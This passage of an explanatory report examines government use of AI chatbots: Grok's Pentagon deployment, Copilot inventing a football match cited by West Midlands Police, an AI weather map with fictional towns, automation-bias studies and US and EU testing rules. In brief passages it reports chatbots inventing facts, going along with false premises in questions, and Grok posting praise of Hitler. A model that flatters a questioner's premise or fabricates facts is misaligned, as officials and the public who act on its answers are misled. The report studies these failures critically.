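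The GSA and the Pentagon both defended their decisions. Gruenbaum, a GSA official, said the agency "rigorously" evaluates models, including xAI's, through an internal review. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department was "excited" to have xAI on board and looked forward to putting Grok on GenAI.mil "in the very near future". The department did so six months later. In the remarks the newspaper quotes, Parnell did not address the specific concerns. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

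### What the senators asked

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, cited Grok's public failures when she questioned its official use in a September 2025 letter to the Pentagon, which had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. She pointed out that Grok had given wrong names, dates and details about historical events and natural disasters (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"*, 2025). She accepted that all large language models make errors, but thought Grok was a special case because Elon Musk had invited X users to help train it and some had replied with conspiracy theories. She also asked who would be accountable if Grok caused an operational or security failure.

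Six Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth on 9 February 2026, after he announced that Grok would join Gemini on the department's network. In their letter (Office of Senator Jon Ossoff, 2026), they cited Grok's remarks about the Holocaust and asked whether the department had reviewed such incidents before the announcement and whether it had comprehensively compared Grok with other products. Such a comparison could show whether Grok's public record reflects a weaker model or just a more visible one.

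Warren (2026) wrote again on 15 March, three weeks after news of the classified agreement. This time she asked what would stop Grok from contributing to "erroneous targeting decisions", and whether the department had put Grok through the testing and evaluation that she called typical of its other purchases. She asked for answers by 30 March, unclassified where possible. Stanley does not mention any such testing in the parts of the June statement that the Justice Department quoted to the court.

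### Why the public failures might not carry over

Several of Grok's worst public failures probably came from the instructions given to the model. xAI blamed the posts praising Hitler on those instructions rather than the underlying model. If that is right, a government version with different instructions would not have produced those posts. But a bad update to the government version could cause other failures, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice them because they can't log in to GenAI.mil.

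Official tools can also answer from approved documents instead of the open web. The Army built Staff Sgt. Star to help recruiters with questions such as which waiver an applicant needs. It answers from a selected set of approved procedures and system guidance, so it should never use a hoax website like the one about an invented hero of the Bondi attack.

The test by Suzgun and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this could help. The six chatbots they tested got about 12% of multiple-choice questions wrong, and 71.5% of those errors began at the search stage. If a perfect set of documents eliminated the search errors and no others, the error rate would fall to about 3.4%. This is a best case, because it assumes that the right document exists and that the chatbot always finds it.

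Real document collections are messier. Adarryl Roberts, the chief information officer of the Defense Logistics Agency, said in October 2026 that his agency was still working towards a single authoritative source of data, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). Until it has one, two official records may disagree, just as two web pages can. An approved manual can also go out of date, and Ahmed and colleagues' experiment showed that one outdated page can easily turn a right answer into a wrong one.

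Government users may also be better than the general public at catching errors. A supply officer who asks about fuel stocks will often know roughly what the answer should be. Hetrick's team builds its tools with the units that will use them and relies on trained staff to spread their use, support that most people who tagged Grok under a war video didn't have.

But the Pentagon can't assume that everyone in its workforce of 3 million is a knowledgeable user, especially after such a hasty launch. Recruiters, for instance, ask Staff Sgt. Star about rules they don't know, so they would find it hard to spot a plausible wrong answer. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to findings by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's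 ambitions* (2026). Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that the staff shortage could make it harder to teach the force about AI, including when to distrust its judgement.

Finally, an official chatbot doesn't have to answer strangers in public, some of whom are trying to make it say something false. Grok's replies on X appeared below other people's posts, and it seems to have taken some answers from them. The government's Grok may not be entirely free of this influence. Stanley wrote that it has features found in no other leading model, but didn't name them in the passages quoted in court. If one of them is access to posts on X, rumours about breaking news could affect its answers.

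### Why they might carry over

Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing to how companies train and score their models. Moving a model to a secure server does not change its training. If the public version tends to invent an answer instead of abstaining, the government's version probably will too, unless someone has trained or instructed it differently.

The same applies to false premises, which GPT-5 handled badly in the test by Suzgun and colleagues. An intelligence officer might ask why a certain brigade had crossed a river when in fact a different brigade had. A model that accepted the mistake could explain the crossing in convincing detail, and Impact Level 5 would not prevent this.

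A closed network could make breaking events harder to handle, because the web supplies corrections and the latest official notices as well as false reports. Accuracy on same-day news fell sharply when Suzgun and colleagues switched off search. A model on a network with no internet connection would have a similar problem unless the department supplied current information. Maven does this for the battlefield, with radar, drone images and other sources. A general chatbot on the same network may have nothing newer than its training text and the files a user uploads.

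Security approval may add to the delay. ChatGPT spent months in testing before it reached GenAI.mil. If staff receive the version that entered testing, their model could be months older than the public one, with an earlier training cutoff. If the department updates the model after approval, staff may have a current version, but an accuracy test of the first version would no longer apply.

Contract limits reduce some of the danger but do not prevent the errors. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its Pentagon contracts prohibit the use of its technology for "high-stakes automated decisions". Because this covers only automated decisions, it does not apply when an officer reads a false answer and then gives an order.

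Whether a public failure carries over therefore depends on its cause:

| Public failure | Probable cause | Would an official version share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok praises Hitler, July 2025 | Old instructions restored by an update | Only if it had the same instructions or suffered a similar mistake |
| Grok names a fictitious hero after the Bondi attack | A hoax website and text pasted in by a user | Unlikely with approved documents, possible with web search or pasted text |
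| Grok says wreckage in Khartoum is a Pakistani airbase | Identifying a video from its caption and the news | Probably, if an analyst asked about the same clip without checking its origin |
| Chatbots say Pope Francis is alive after his death | Outdated information | Probably, and perhaps more often on a closed network |
| GPT-5 accepts altered details in news questions | The model's tendency to go along with the question | Probably |

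The last column is a judgement, because no one has published a test of the official versions on these cases. The causes of failure that seem most likely to carry over to those versions also matter most in a breaking event. Separate instructions would probably keep an official tool from repeating Grok's statements about Hitler, but they wouldn't include the news that the sheriff had reimposed an evacuation order five minutes ago.

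### What evidence would settle the question

A tester could ask the public and official versions of a chatbot the same questions on the same day and compare their mistakes. Suppose each version gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If the errors were unrelated, about ten questions would be missed by both versions by chance, compared with almost all 100 if the public failures carried over completely.

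Some questions are hard for every model, so the tester should also include a chatbot from another company. If the two versions of Grok shared 60 errors while public Grok and ChatGPT shared 55, most of the overlap would come from difficult questions. If public Grok and ChatGPT shared only 15, many of public Grok's weaknesses would have carried over to the official version. The published results would have to name the versions and state which documents and search tools each one could use, since those differences could explain the gap in shared errors.

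The government has released nothing like this in the court motion, or in the August announcements as Vincent and Quiroz-Gutierrez describe them. The Pentagon may have run such tests and kept the results classified, particularly for targeting. It could still publish a comparison using unclassified questions about past floods, elections and attacks without revealing anything about its operations.

The closest public evidence about an official tool is the small test of Cal Fire's chatbot, which gave a different answer about packing for an evacuation when one word in the question changed. The test shows that a government agency's chatbot can be inconsistent, but it tells us little about GenAI.mil, which has different models and users.

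AI companies have themselves objected to tests run through developer channels. If results don't transfer even between two public versions of the same product, then high and low scores for public ChatGPT or Gemini are equally weak evidence about the versions on GenAI.mil, and an agency can't dismiss the public failures while relying on the public successes.

Without a direct comparison, the best starting estimate of an official chatbot's error rate is the public version's error rate on similar questions. An agency could reasonably lower that estimate for a tool like Staff Sgt. Star, which answers a narrow range of questions from approved documents. It should probably raise the estimate for questions about an event that began an hour ago, when the chatbot runs on a network that may not have received the news.

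## What has happened when officials relied on a false answer?

In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias came ashore on the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a graphic showing where a "sting jet", a narrow stream of very strong wind, might hit the coast. He had made the graphic with a chatbot, and it was wrong. Grist heard this from Laura Myers, director of the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, who had heard it from a meteorologist. The article doesn't name the county or the chatbot, explain how the winds shown were wrong, or say whether the manager withdrew the graphic.

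Myers said the manager wanted people in his county to focus on the risk, so he asked the chatbot for help. "It did what he wanted it to do," she said, "but it was not meteorologically accurate." He already knew what he wanted the graphic to show, so his request probably worked like a leading question. A forecaster could have checked the graphic before it went out, but nothing in Myers's account suggests that the manager asked one.

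### Why emergency managers use chatbots

Most emergency agencies don't let their staff use generative AI, but the experts Grist interviewed were certain that many employees use it anyway. Sarah Miller, a professor of emergency management, said they use personal or free accounts. A ban may therefore just hide this use, leaving the agency unable to tell which model wrote a message or what the employee asked it.

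The case for using chatbots to write emergency alerts is that people often write bad ones. A few weeks after the Thomas Fire of 2017 in California, heavy rain threatened the town of Montecito with mudslides. Santa Barbara County told people in the "voluntary evacuation zone" to stay alert and be ready to leave, when most of them should have left at once. The mudslide killed 23 people. In Australia in 2019, officials warned of wildfires with the phrase "Watch and Act". The government later said the phrase had caused significant confusion.

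Many agencies are also short of staff, and their officials rarely get to practise. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, described an official who sent his only alert 15 years ago and now has a chemical plume approaching and the phone ringing. Dale thinks AI would probably do a better job.

In an example from Grist, a chatbot made a flood alert clearer but left key details to be filled in. A New Mexico county had sent an alert that began "Breeched banks" and told people to evacuate, without naming the place or the sender. Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher, gave it to a model made by EM1, a start-up that sells AI software to emergency managers. The model's version named the county and told people to head for higher ground and stay out of floodwater. It left bracketed blanks for the location of the flood, the area to evacuate and the official source of updates.

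Those blanks are the most reassuring part of the example, because the model could easily have made up a location. An official who knows the facts can fill in the blanks and still benefit from the clearer wording. The Alabama manager seems to have relied on the chatbot for the facts as well as the wording.

EM1's executives say their model is already better than almost any human emergency manager, but they base this on the company's own tests. EM1 used Sutton's research to train the model, so she is not an independent judge. About a hundred government agencies and school districts have contracts with EM1, and none of them yet uses it to automate extreme weather alerts. Dale would let a chatbot draft an alert but would decide himself whether to send it. This works if the official can judge the draft, but the inexperienced officials who need the most help are also the least able to spot a mistake.

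### The football match that never happened

The best-documented case comes from England. Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police advised against letting the Israeli club's fans attend. The advice went to the city's safety advisory group, which includes the council, the police and others. One police report to the group cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham United, another English club, on 9 November 2023. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot had made up the match.

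Two official inquiries reconstructed what happened. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, gave his preliminary findings in a letter to the home secretary (Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). MPs on the Home Affairs Committee published their findings in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | A police commander writes to the advisory group about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024. Some of his claims come from an AI search. |
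| 16 October | After an oral police briefing, the group advises Aston Villa to give away fans no tickets. |
| 24 October | The group reconsiders, using a written police report that includes the invented match. |
| 1 December | The chief constable, Craig Guildford, tells MPs that the match came from "social media scraping" and not from AI. |
| 6 January 2026 | He tells them that the force does not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. |
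| 12 January | He writes to MPs that the match came from Copilot. |

The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because the group had advised the ban eight days before the police submitted the report. Other AI output may have contributed. The Home Affairs Committee found that the letter of 10 October contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some from an AI search, but did not identify which. According to Cooke, the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies in their briefing on 16 October, but the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban. The police also had genuine grounds for concern, including intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match.

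Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report and attributes only one, the match that Copilot invented, to AI. The report also said, for example, that Maccabi fans had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river". Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one Maccabi fan had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Cooke concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. An officer looking for evidence to support a decision that the force has already recommended has little reason to question a helpful search result.

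Several people could have caught the invented match. The person who ran the search could have checked West Ham's past fixtures. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure, but some of the material bypassed it, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the real match did not help prepare the report. The commander who wrote the report and the senior leaders who approved it also missed the error. The advisory group's chair had asked for "robust" information, but the committee found that the group did not challenge the police enough.

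Guildford then gave MPs the wrong explanation twice. He said he honestly believed it, and the committee accepted that he had not misled MPs intentionally, but it criticised his "lack of professional curiosity". Some people in the force knew about the AI search by his second appearance. An honest mistake like this is easy to make. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* points out that Google's search results and Microsoft's Edge browser now include AI. Staff may use it without realising, so asking them whether they did is not a dependable check.

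On 17 September, before the ban, an independent ethics panel asked whether officers would receive training on Copilot, according to The JC, a British Jewish newspaper. An assistant chief constable replied that the force had written a policy on permitted uses and was assessing training needs, but that training all officers would probably be very expensive. The evidence given to the committee suggests that whoever ran the search was not authorised to use Copilot.

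Guildford retired in January after the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him. His temporary replacement, Scott Green, suspended Copilot "until further notice" and promised training across the force, according to The JC. The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026), opened an investigation that includes the use of AI and wrote to the Home Affairs Committee about it in August. The committee asked the government to consider whether advisory groups need more guidance on challenging evidence. The government has agreed to explore this, according to a summary of the committee's *4th Special Report* (2026).

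### The towns that don't exist

On 3 January 2026 the US National Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast map for Camas Prairie, Idaho, that included two towns that do not exist (Mellen (2026), in *‘Whata Bod’*). The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed weaker gusts in "Whata Bod".

A spokeswoman, Erica Grow Cei, confirmed that the office had used AI to create the base map for the forecast. Her statement, quoted in beSpacific's *‘Whata Bod’*, called the names "illegible", but "Orangeotild" is a legible name for a place that doesn't exist. The winds probably came from the normal forecast, since she mentioned AI only in connection with the map.

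Anyone at the office who knew the area could have caught the error by reading the map before posting it. The map stayed online until Monday, when the office deleted it the same day the Washington Post asked about it. The replacement map also seemed to be AI-generated, though it had fewer errors, according to Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns*. The agency had already made at least one similar mistake in the past year, the Post reported in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *An AI-Generated NWS Map Invented Fake Towns In Idaho*. Cei said the agency does not commonly use AI for public content but does not prohibit it. Hundreds of employees had left over the past year, according to Vice's *An AI-Generated NWS Map Invented Fake Towns in Idaho*, but nobody has shown that short staffing caused this error.

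The map seems to have done no harm, and its silly names made it easy to catch. A map that put real towns in the wrong valley would have been more dangerous because it would have looked normal. Gizmodo reports that this map contained geographical errors too, but the names got most of the attention.

### The military record

The main studies of how people in national security respond to AI advice report no comparable military or intelligence case. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describe real accidents, but none caused by a language model. This is weak evidence that such accidents haven't happened. A newspaper and two public inquiries brought the West Midlands case to light, but a similar error in a classified assessment might never become public.

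Older accidents show that people can err by trusting an automated system too much or by rejecting it when it is right. In 2003 the US Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that its operators' established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

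### Experiments on automation bias

The Patriot accidents are an example of *automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. This bias can lead people to act on bad advice or to miss a danger because no alarm went off. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is *algorithm aversion*.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice in a military task. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which some features were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture.

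In most rounds the participant gave an answer, received a recommendation from an adviser and could then change the answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time, and did so more often in the harder rounds. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew somewhat more, and 16% for those who knew most. A little knowledge of AI therefore seems to make people more willing to follow its advice.

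These figures don't directly measure automation bias, because they include people who rightly accepted good advice. People also deferred to humans, and when the adviser was "extensively tested", they switched slightly more often for a human analyst than for an AI. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers.

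Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Result | General public | West Point cadets |
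|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated share of trials with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the most useful for judging how well a human check works. Even with the evidence in front of them, members of the public accepted about one in every five or six wrong recommendations, and cadets about one in twelve. The estimates adjust for practice scores and knowledge of AI, so the cadets' greater skill at the task doesn't fully explain the gap. Military training might explain it, but the researchers did not test this. The public also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, when most people had less experience with AI.

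The last row includes every case in which a participant did not switch to good advice, whatever the reason. This happened often in both groups, but the researchers acknowledge that some participants may have been confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of the AI.

The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6%). The advice was right or wrong at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, and the cadets were responding to the description. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust, and trusting a tested system more would be sensible in real life. But staff who hear that a chatbot has passed months of security testing may likewise assume that its answers are accurate.

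Neither study used a chatbot. The adviser gave a one-word verdict, whereas a chatbot gives fluent reasons and links, which could make a wrong answer more convincing or easier to check. Participants also had to give their own answer before seeing the advice. An official who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually has no answer to compare with the chatbot's, so these experiments may understate how often officials would rely on a false answer.

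### When a human check works

A person can catch a false answer only by comparing it with something else, such as their own knowledge or an independent source. Suppose the sheriff reimposes the evacuation order on the whole town at 7:05. At 7:10, a county duty officer has 30 seconds to approve a chatbot's draft reply to residents, which says that the order no longer covers the east side. She can see the mistake if she has the sheriff's log open, but not if she has only the draft and the web pages that the chatbot found. Her approval could even do harm, because residents would probably trust a message from the county more than one from a chatbot.

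The experiments provide little evidence about officials who have no independent source. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds from their measure of automation bias because one feature was fully hidden, so participants could not verify the advice. Someone in that position can only decide whether to believe it. Better training can make them more cautious, but it can't give them the information they need to check the advice.

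Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all trust the same unverified report. If four reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of catching an error, only about 6% of errors would get past all of them. If all four simply trusted the report, every error in it could get through. Something similar happened in Birmingham, where the invented match passed through several levels of the police force and then reached the advisory group.

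More accurate tools can also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers and reviewers catch 80% of them, so 20 reach the public. A better chatbot makes only 20 errors in 1,000 answers, but reviewers trust it more and catch just 40% of them, so 12 reach the public. The better chatbot makes 80% fewer errors, but the number that reach the public falls by only 40%. Measuring the real figures would require testing officials and the tool together.

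Time pressure makes all of this worse. A chatbot can produce a draft in seconds, but checking an evacuation zone against a map takes as long as before.

Officials can check a chatbot's answer more effectively by writing down what they know before they see it, as the participants in the experiments did. They can also trace each place, time and number to a source outside the chatbot, concentrating on the few facts that people will act on. Kahn and colleagues report that the designs that best reduce automation bias encourage this kind of independent verification, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

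Even in the first minutes of an emergency, officials often know some facts better than any chatbot. A sheriff who has ordered an evacuation can safely use a chatbot to improve the wording of his alert. If the chatbot adds a claim he can't verify in time, such as where the fire will be in an hour, he can cut it. The emergency manager in Alabama could have warned people about the hurricane and linked to the official forecast without publishing a graphic.

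## What testing do governments require before official use?

Officials could judge a chatbot's draft better if their agency had measured how often the chatbot gets that kind of task wrong. US rules require federal agencies to test AI before relying on it for decisions that affect people's safety, but the rules don't set a maximum error rate. They also exempt many military systems and don't apply to local officials. Of the officials in the cases above who relied on false answers, only the National Weather Service staff in Montana work for an agency the rules cover.

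### Security, harmful output and accuracy

A government that says it has tested a chatbot may mean any of three things. The table illustrates each with a chatbot that tells residents whether an evacuation order is in force.

| Kind of test | Example | What the agency would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Security authorisation | Impact Level 5 approval for ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | Whether an intruder could read residents' addresses or alter the stored notices |
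| Harmful or biased output | Asking matched questions about two political parties | Whether the chatbot abuses residents or favours a party |
| Factual accuracy on the task | Asking about past evacuations and checking the answers against the sheriff's log | How often the chatbot says an order is over when it is still in force |

A chatbot could pass the first two tests and still direct a resident into the fire. US policy partly reflects this distinction by requiring civilian agencies to review the risks of a particular use of AI separately from the security of the underlying computer system.

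### What federal agencies must do

That requirement comes from M-25-21, a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by OMB director Vought (2025), set extra duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person approves every decision. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including the safety-critical functions of emergency services and the diagnosis of patients.

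Before using high-impact AI, an agency must run tests that reflect the results it expects in the real world. If the company keeps its model secret, the agency can put questions to the chatbot and study the answers, or send the company test questions and get the results back. The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the AI with the agency's existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it, and stop using it if it no longer meets the requirements.

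Suppose a federal disaster agency asks its evacuation chatbot 200 questions and gets 20 wrong answers, 12 of which say that an order has ended when it hasn't. The agency has done its testing, but Vought's memo doesn't specify whether 20 errors are too many or whether those 12 matter more than the other eight, so the official who signs has to decide. Vought may not have set a single limit because none would suit every federal use of AI, but he could have required each agency to choose its own limit before testing and to publish the result.

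This chatbot probably qualifies as high-impact under Vought's general definition, which doesn't contain the word "agency". But his list covers AI that is a principal basis for "an agency decision or action", so an official who wanted to avoid the extra work could also argue that the chatbot doesn't qualify, because the resident decides whether to drive home.

Agencies must reassess a system after any change that makes earlier test results misleading, but they may not know when a vendor has made one. In July 2025, for example, xAI changed Grok's behaviour overnight by altering its instructions. An agency's own monitoring might reveal such a change, but perhaps only after some residents have received wrong answers.

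### Exemptions and waivers

Small, short pilot projects do not have to meet the testing requirements if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or hinder critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The critical-operations ground could easily apply during a disaster, when an agency is short of staff and has no time to test.

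The Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer can waive any requirement of the department's own AI directive, including its bans on certain uses, under a version that took effect in September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". A waiver must still comply with government-wide policy, including M-25-21, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center thinks a capable officer could explain away any conflict with that policy.

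### Did agencies meet the deadline?

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which reporters contacted 28 agencies, found that compliance varied widely. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for each of its 90 high-impact uses, which include reviewing breast exams. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own published list showed the independent review was unfinished.

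Some agencies instead reclassified tools as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory. This may have been correct, since office software is not usually a principal basis for decisions about safety. But Copilot invented the football match that West Midlands Police cited in a safety report, so a general office tool can influence a decision that nobody anticipated when classifying it. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that some uses of AI in evaluating job applicants probably fall outside the high-impact category too, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

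The departments of Homeland Security and Commerce were among those that had neither answered FedScoop nor published an updated list. These two matter most in a disaster, because Homeland Security includes the Federal Emergency Management Agency and Commerce includes the National Weather Service. They may have done the testing without publishing anything. Homeland Security had also been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said "people knew this deadline was coming up".

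The published lists mostly record whether an agency has completed each step, so even a complete entry is little evidence that a system is accurate. Auditors examined five high-impact systems that help select tax cases at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. Two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data-quality tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. Staff said they had checked the data, and they may well have, but nobody else can verify this without records.

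In Government Accountability Office interviews with officials at five agencies, including the departments of Defense and Homeland Security, early testing and continuous evaluation came up as one of the main difficulties in buying AI.

### Truthfulness as a contract term

A second OMB memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025), turned a July 2025 order by President Trump into contract requirements. The order required language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful, to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and not to favour an ideology. A chatbot that met the requirement on uncertainty would avoid many of the errors described so far. For example, it would have said that nobody yet knew who had shot Charlie Kirk.

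Agencies don't have to test whether a model meets this standard. They must ask the seller for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad answers, and a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores. They may also ask for the model's instructions for handling contradictory information, its accuracy scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions, or other details. The seller supplies all of this, and has an obvious interest in choosing tests on which its model scores well. A model's score on general trivia is also little evidence of how accurately it would answer questions about evacuation orders.

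The memo also does not specify how many false answers break the rule. Every model that Suzgun and colleagues tested gave some wrong answers about the news, so an agency that required a model to make no errors could not buy any of them. In practice, the clause gives agencies a way to complain, and to end the contract if the seller refuses to fix a violation.

Departments, including the Department of Energy (2026), have been adding the requirement to their purchasing rules. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reports that the Pentagon did so in a memo dated 20 October 2026, which describes compliance as mandatory but lets each part of the department adapt the wording to the risk. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice of a suspected violation. That is reasonable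 for a contract dispute but too slow to help an officer who received a false answer about a bridge that morning.

The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It applies in full only to new purchases. Agencies need to amend older contracts only where practicable, or before extending them. The Pentagon's contract with xAI predates the memo, so the stricter terms may not apply to it yet.

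### The Pentagon's own rules

Neither OMB memo covers national security systems, a legal category that includes classified military networks, although Vought encourages agencies to follow M-26-04 there too. Maven, which the Pentagon used with Grok for targeting in Iran, is almost certainly in this category. GenAI.mil's status is less clear because it handles only unclassified work. If it isn't a national security system, M-25-21 applies to its high-impact uses, but the public might still learn nothing, since the Defense Department doesn't have to publish a list of its AI uses.

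For exempt systems, Vought refers agencies to the Pentagon's own policies. One is a directive on autonomous weapons, which was not written for chatbots that answer officers' questions. Another is the department's 2022 Responsible AI strategy. The department had not finished 29 of the strategy's 64 planned efforts by April 2026, Military Times reports. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other things, including guidance on generative AI.

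The strategy builds on six principles the Pentagon set out in 2021, which include verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who led GAO's audit of the policy, said "it's not a department instruction" but something the department has signalled people should do, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The ten projects are a small share of the 378 uses the department had reported by February 2026, and some were at an early stage. They included target recognition and surveillance tools, so the survey is weak evidence about chatbots.

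The Pentagon has prioritised speed in 2026. Its AI strategy, issued in January, seeks to accelerate development across the department, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Independent testing has not kept up. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is responsible for establishing whether new weapons work before troops receive them. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the department's fast tracks for new equipment. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) had already concluded that the department needed to update its testing policies. These findings concern equipment in general, and a subscription to a commercial chatbot may never reach the testing office.

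No accuracy results for the models on GenAI.mil seem to have been published. The August press releases for ChatGPT and Grok gave their Impact Level, which concerns security. It's also unclear whether Senator Warren got an answer when she asked how the Pentagon had tested Grok.

Outsiders may now find it harder to learn more. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which oversees AI across the department, the Super Intelligence Office. Existing programmes are continuing, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. But Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office also redesigned its website, and that experts have urged it to give the public the kind of information it used to supply.

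### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act is stricter about one kind of emergency system. It classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to assess emergency calls or decide which calls get police, firefighters or ambulances first. The maker of a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't set a minimum figure either, but buyers at least receive one for the system, whereas the American 911 centre that used an AI translator had no evaluation data.

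These duties are not yet in force, because the EU postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A chatbot that tells residents whether to evacuate probably falls outside the emergency-call category, since it neither sorts calls nor sends help.

In January 2024, Britain's Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, reported on an early pilot of GOV.UK Chat, a tool that answers questions from the site's pages. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but the service concluded that they were not accurate enough for a government website, and it found a few fabrications. These results show why an agency shouldn't use satisfaction surveys to measure accuracy. People who ask how to claim a benefit usually don't know the answer, so they may be happy with a wrong one. The model used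 in the pilot is now very old, so the results don't show how well the tool works today.

### The case for moving fast

Supporters of rapid adoption argue that delay also does harm. A Pentagon official told Vincent in August that the department was moving "at wartime speed" so that it could "experiment, iterate, and deploy capabilities faster than our adversaries can adapt". In M-25-21, Vought wants agencies to "lessen the burden of bureaucratic restrictions" so that the public gets better services sooner. Human officials also make mistakes, as the vague evacuation notice before the Montecito mudslide showed, and an agency that spends a year testing a better tool will keep making those mistakes in the meantime.

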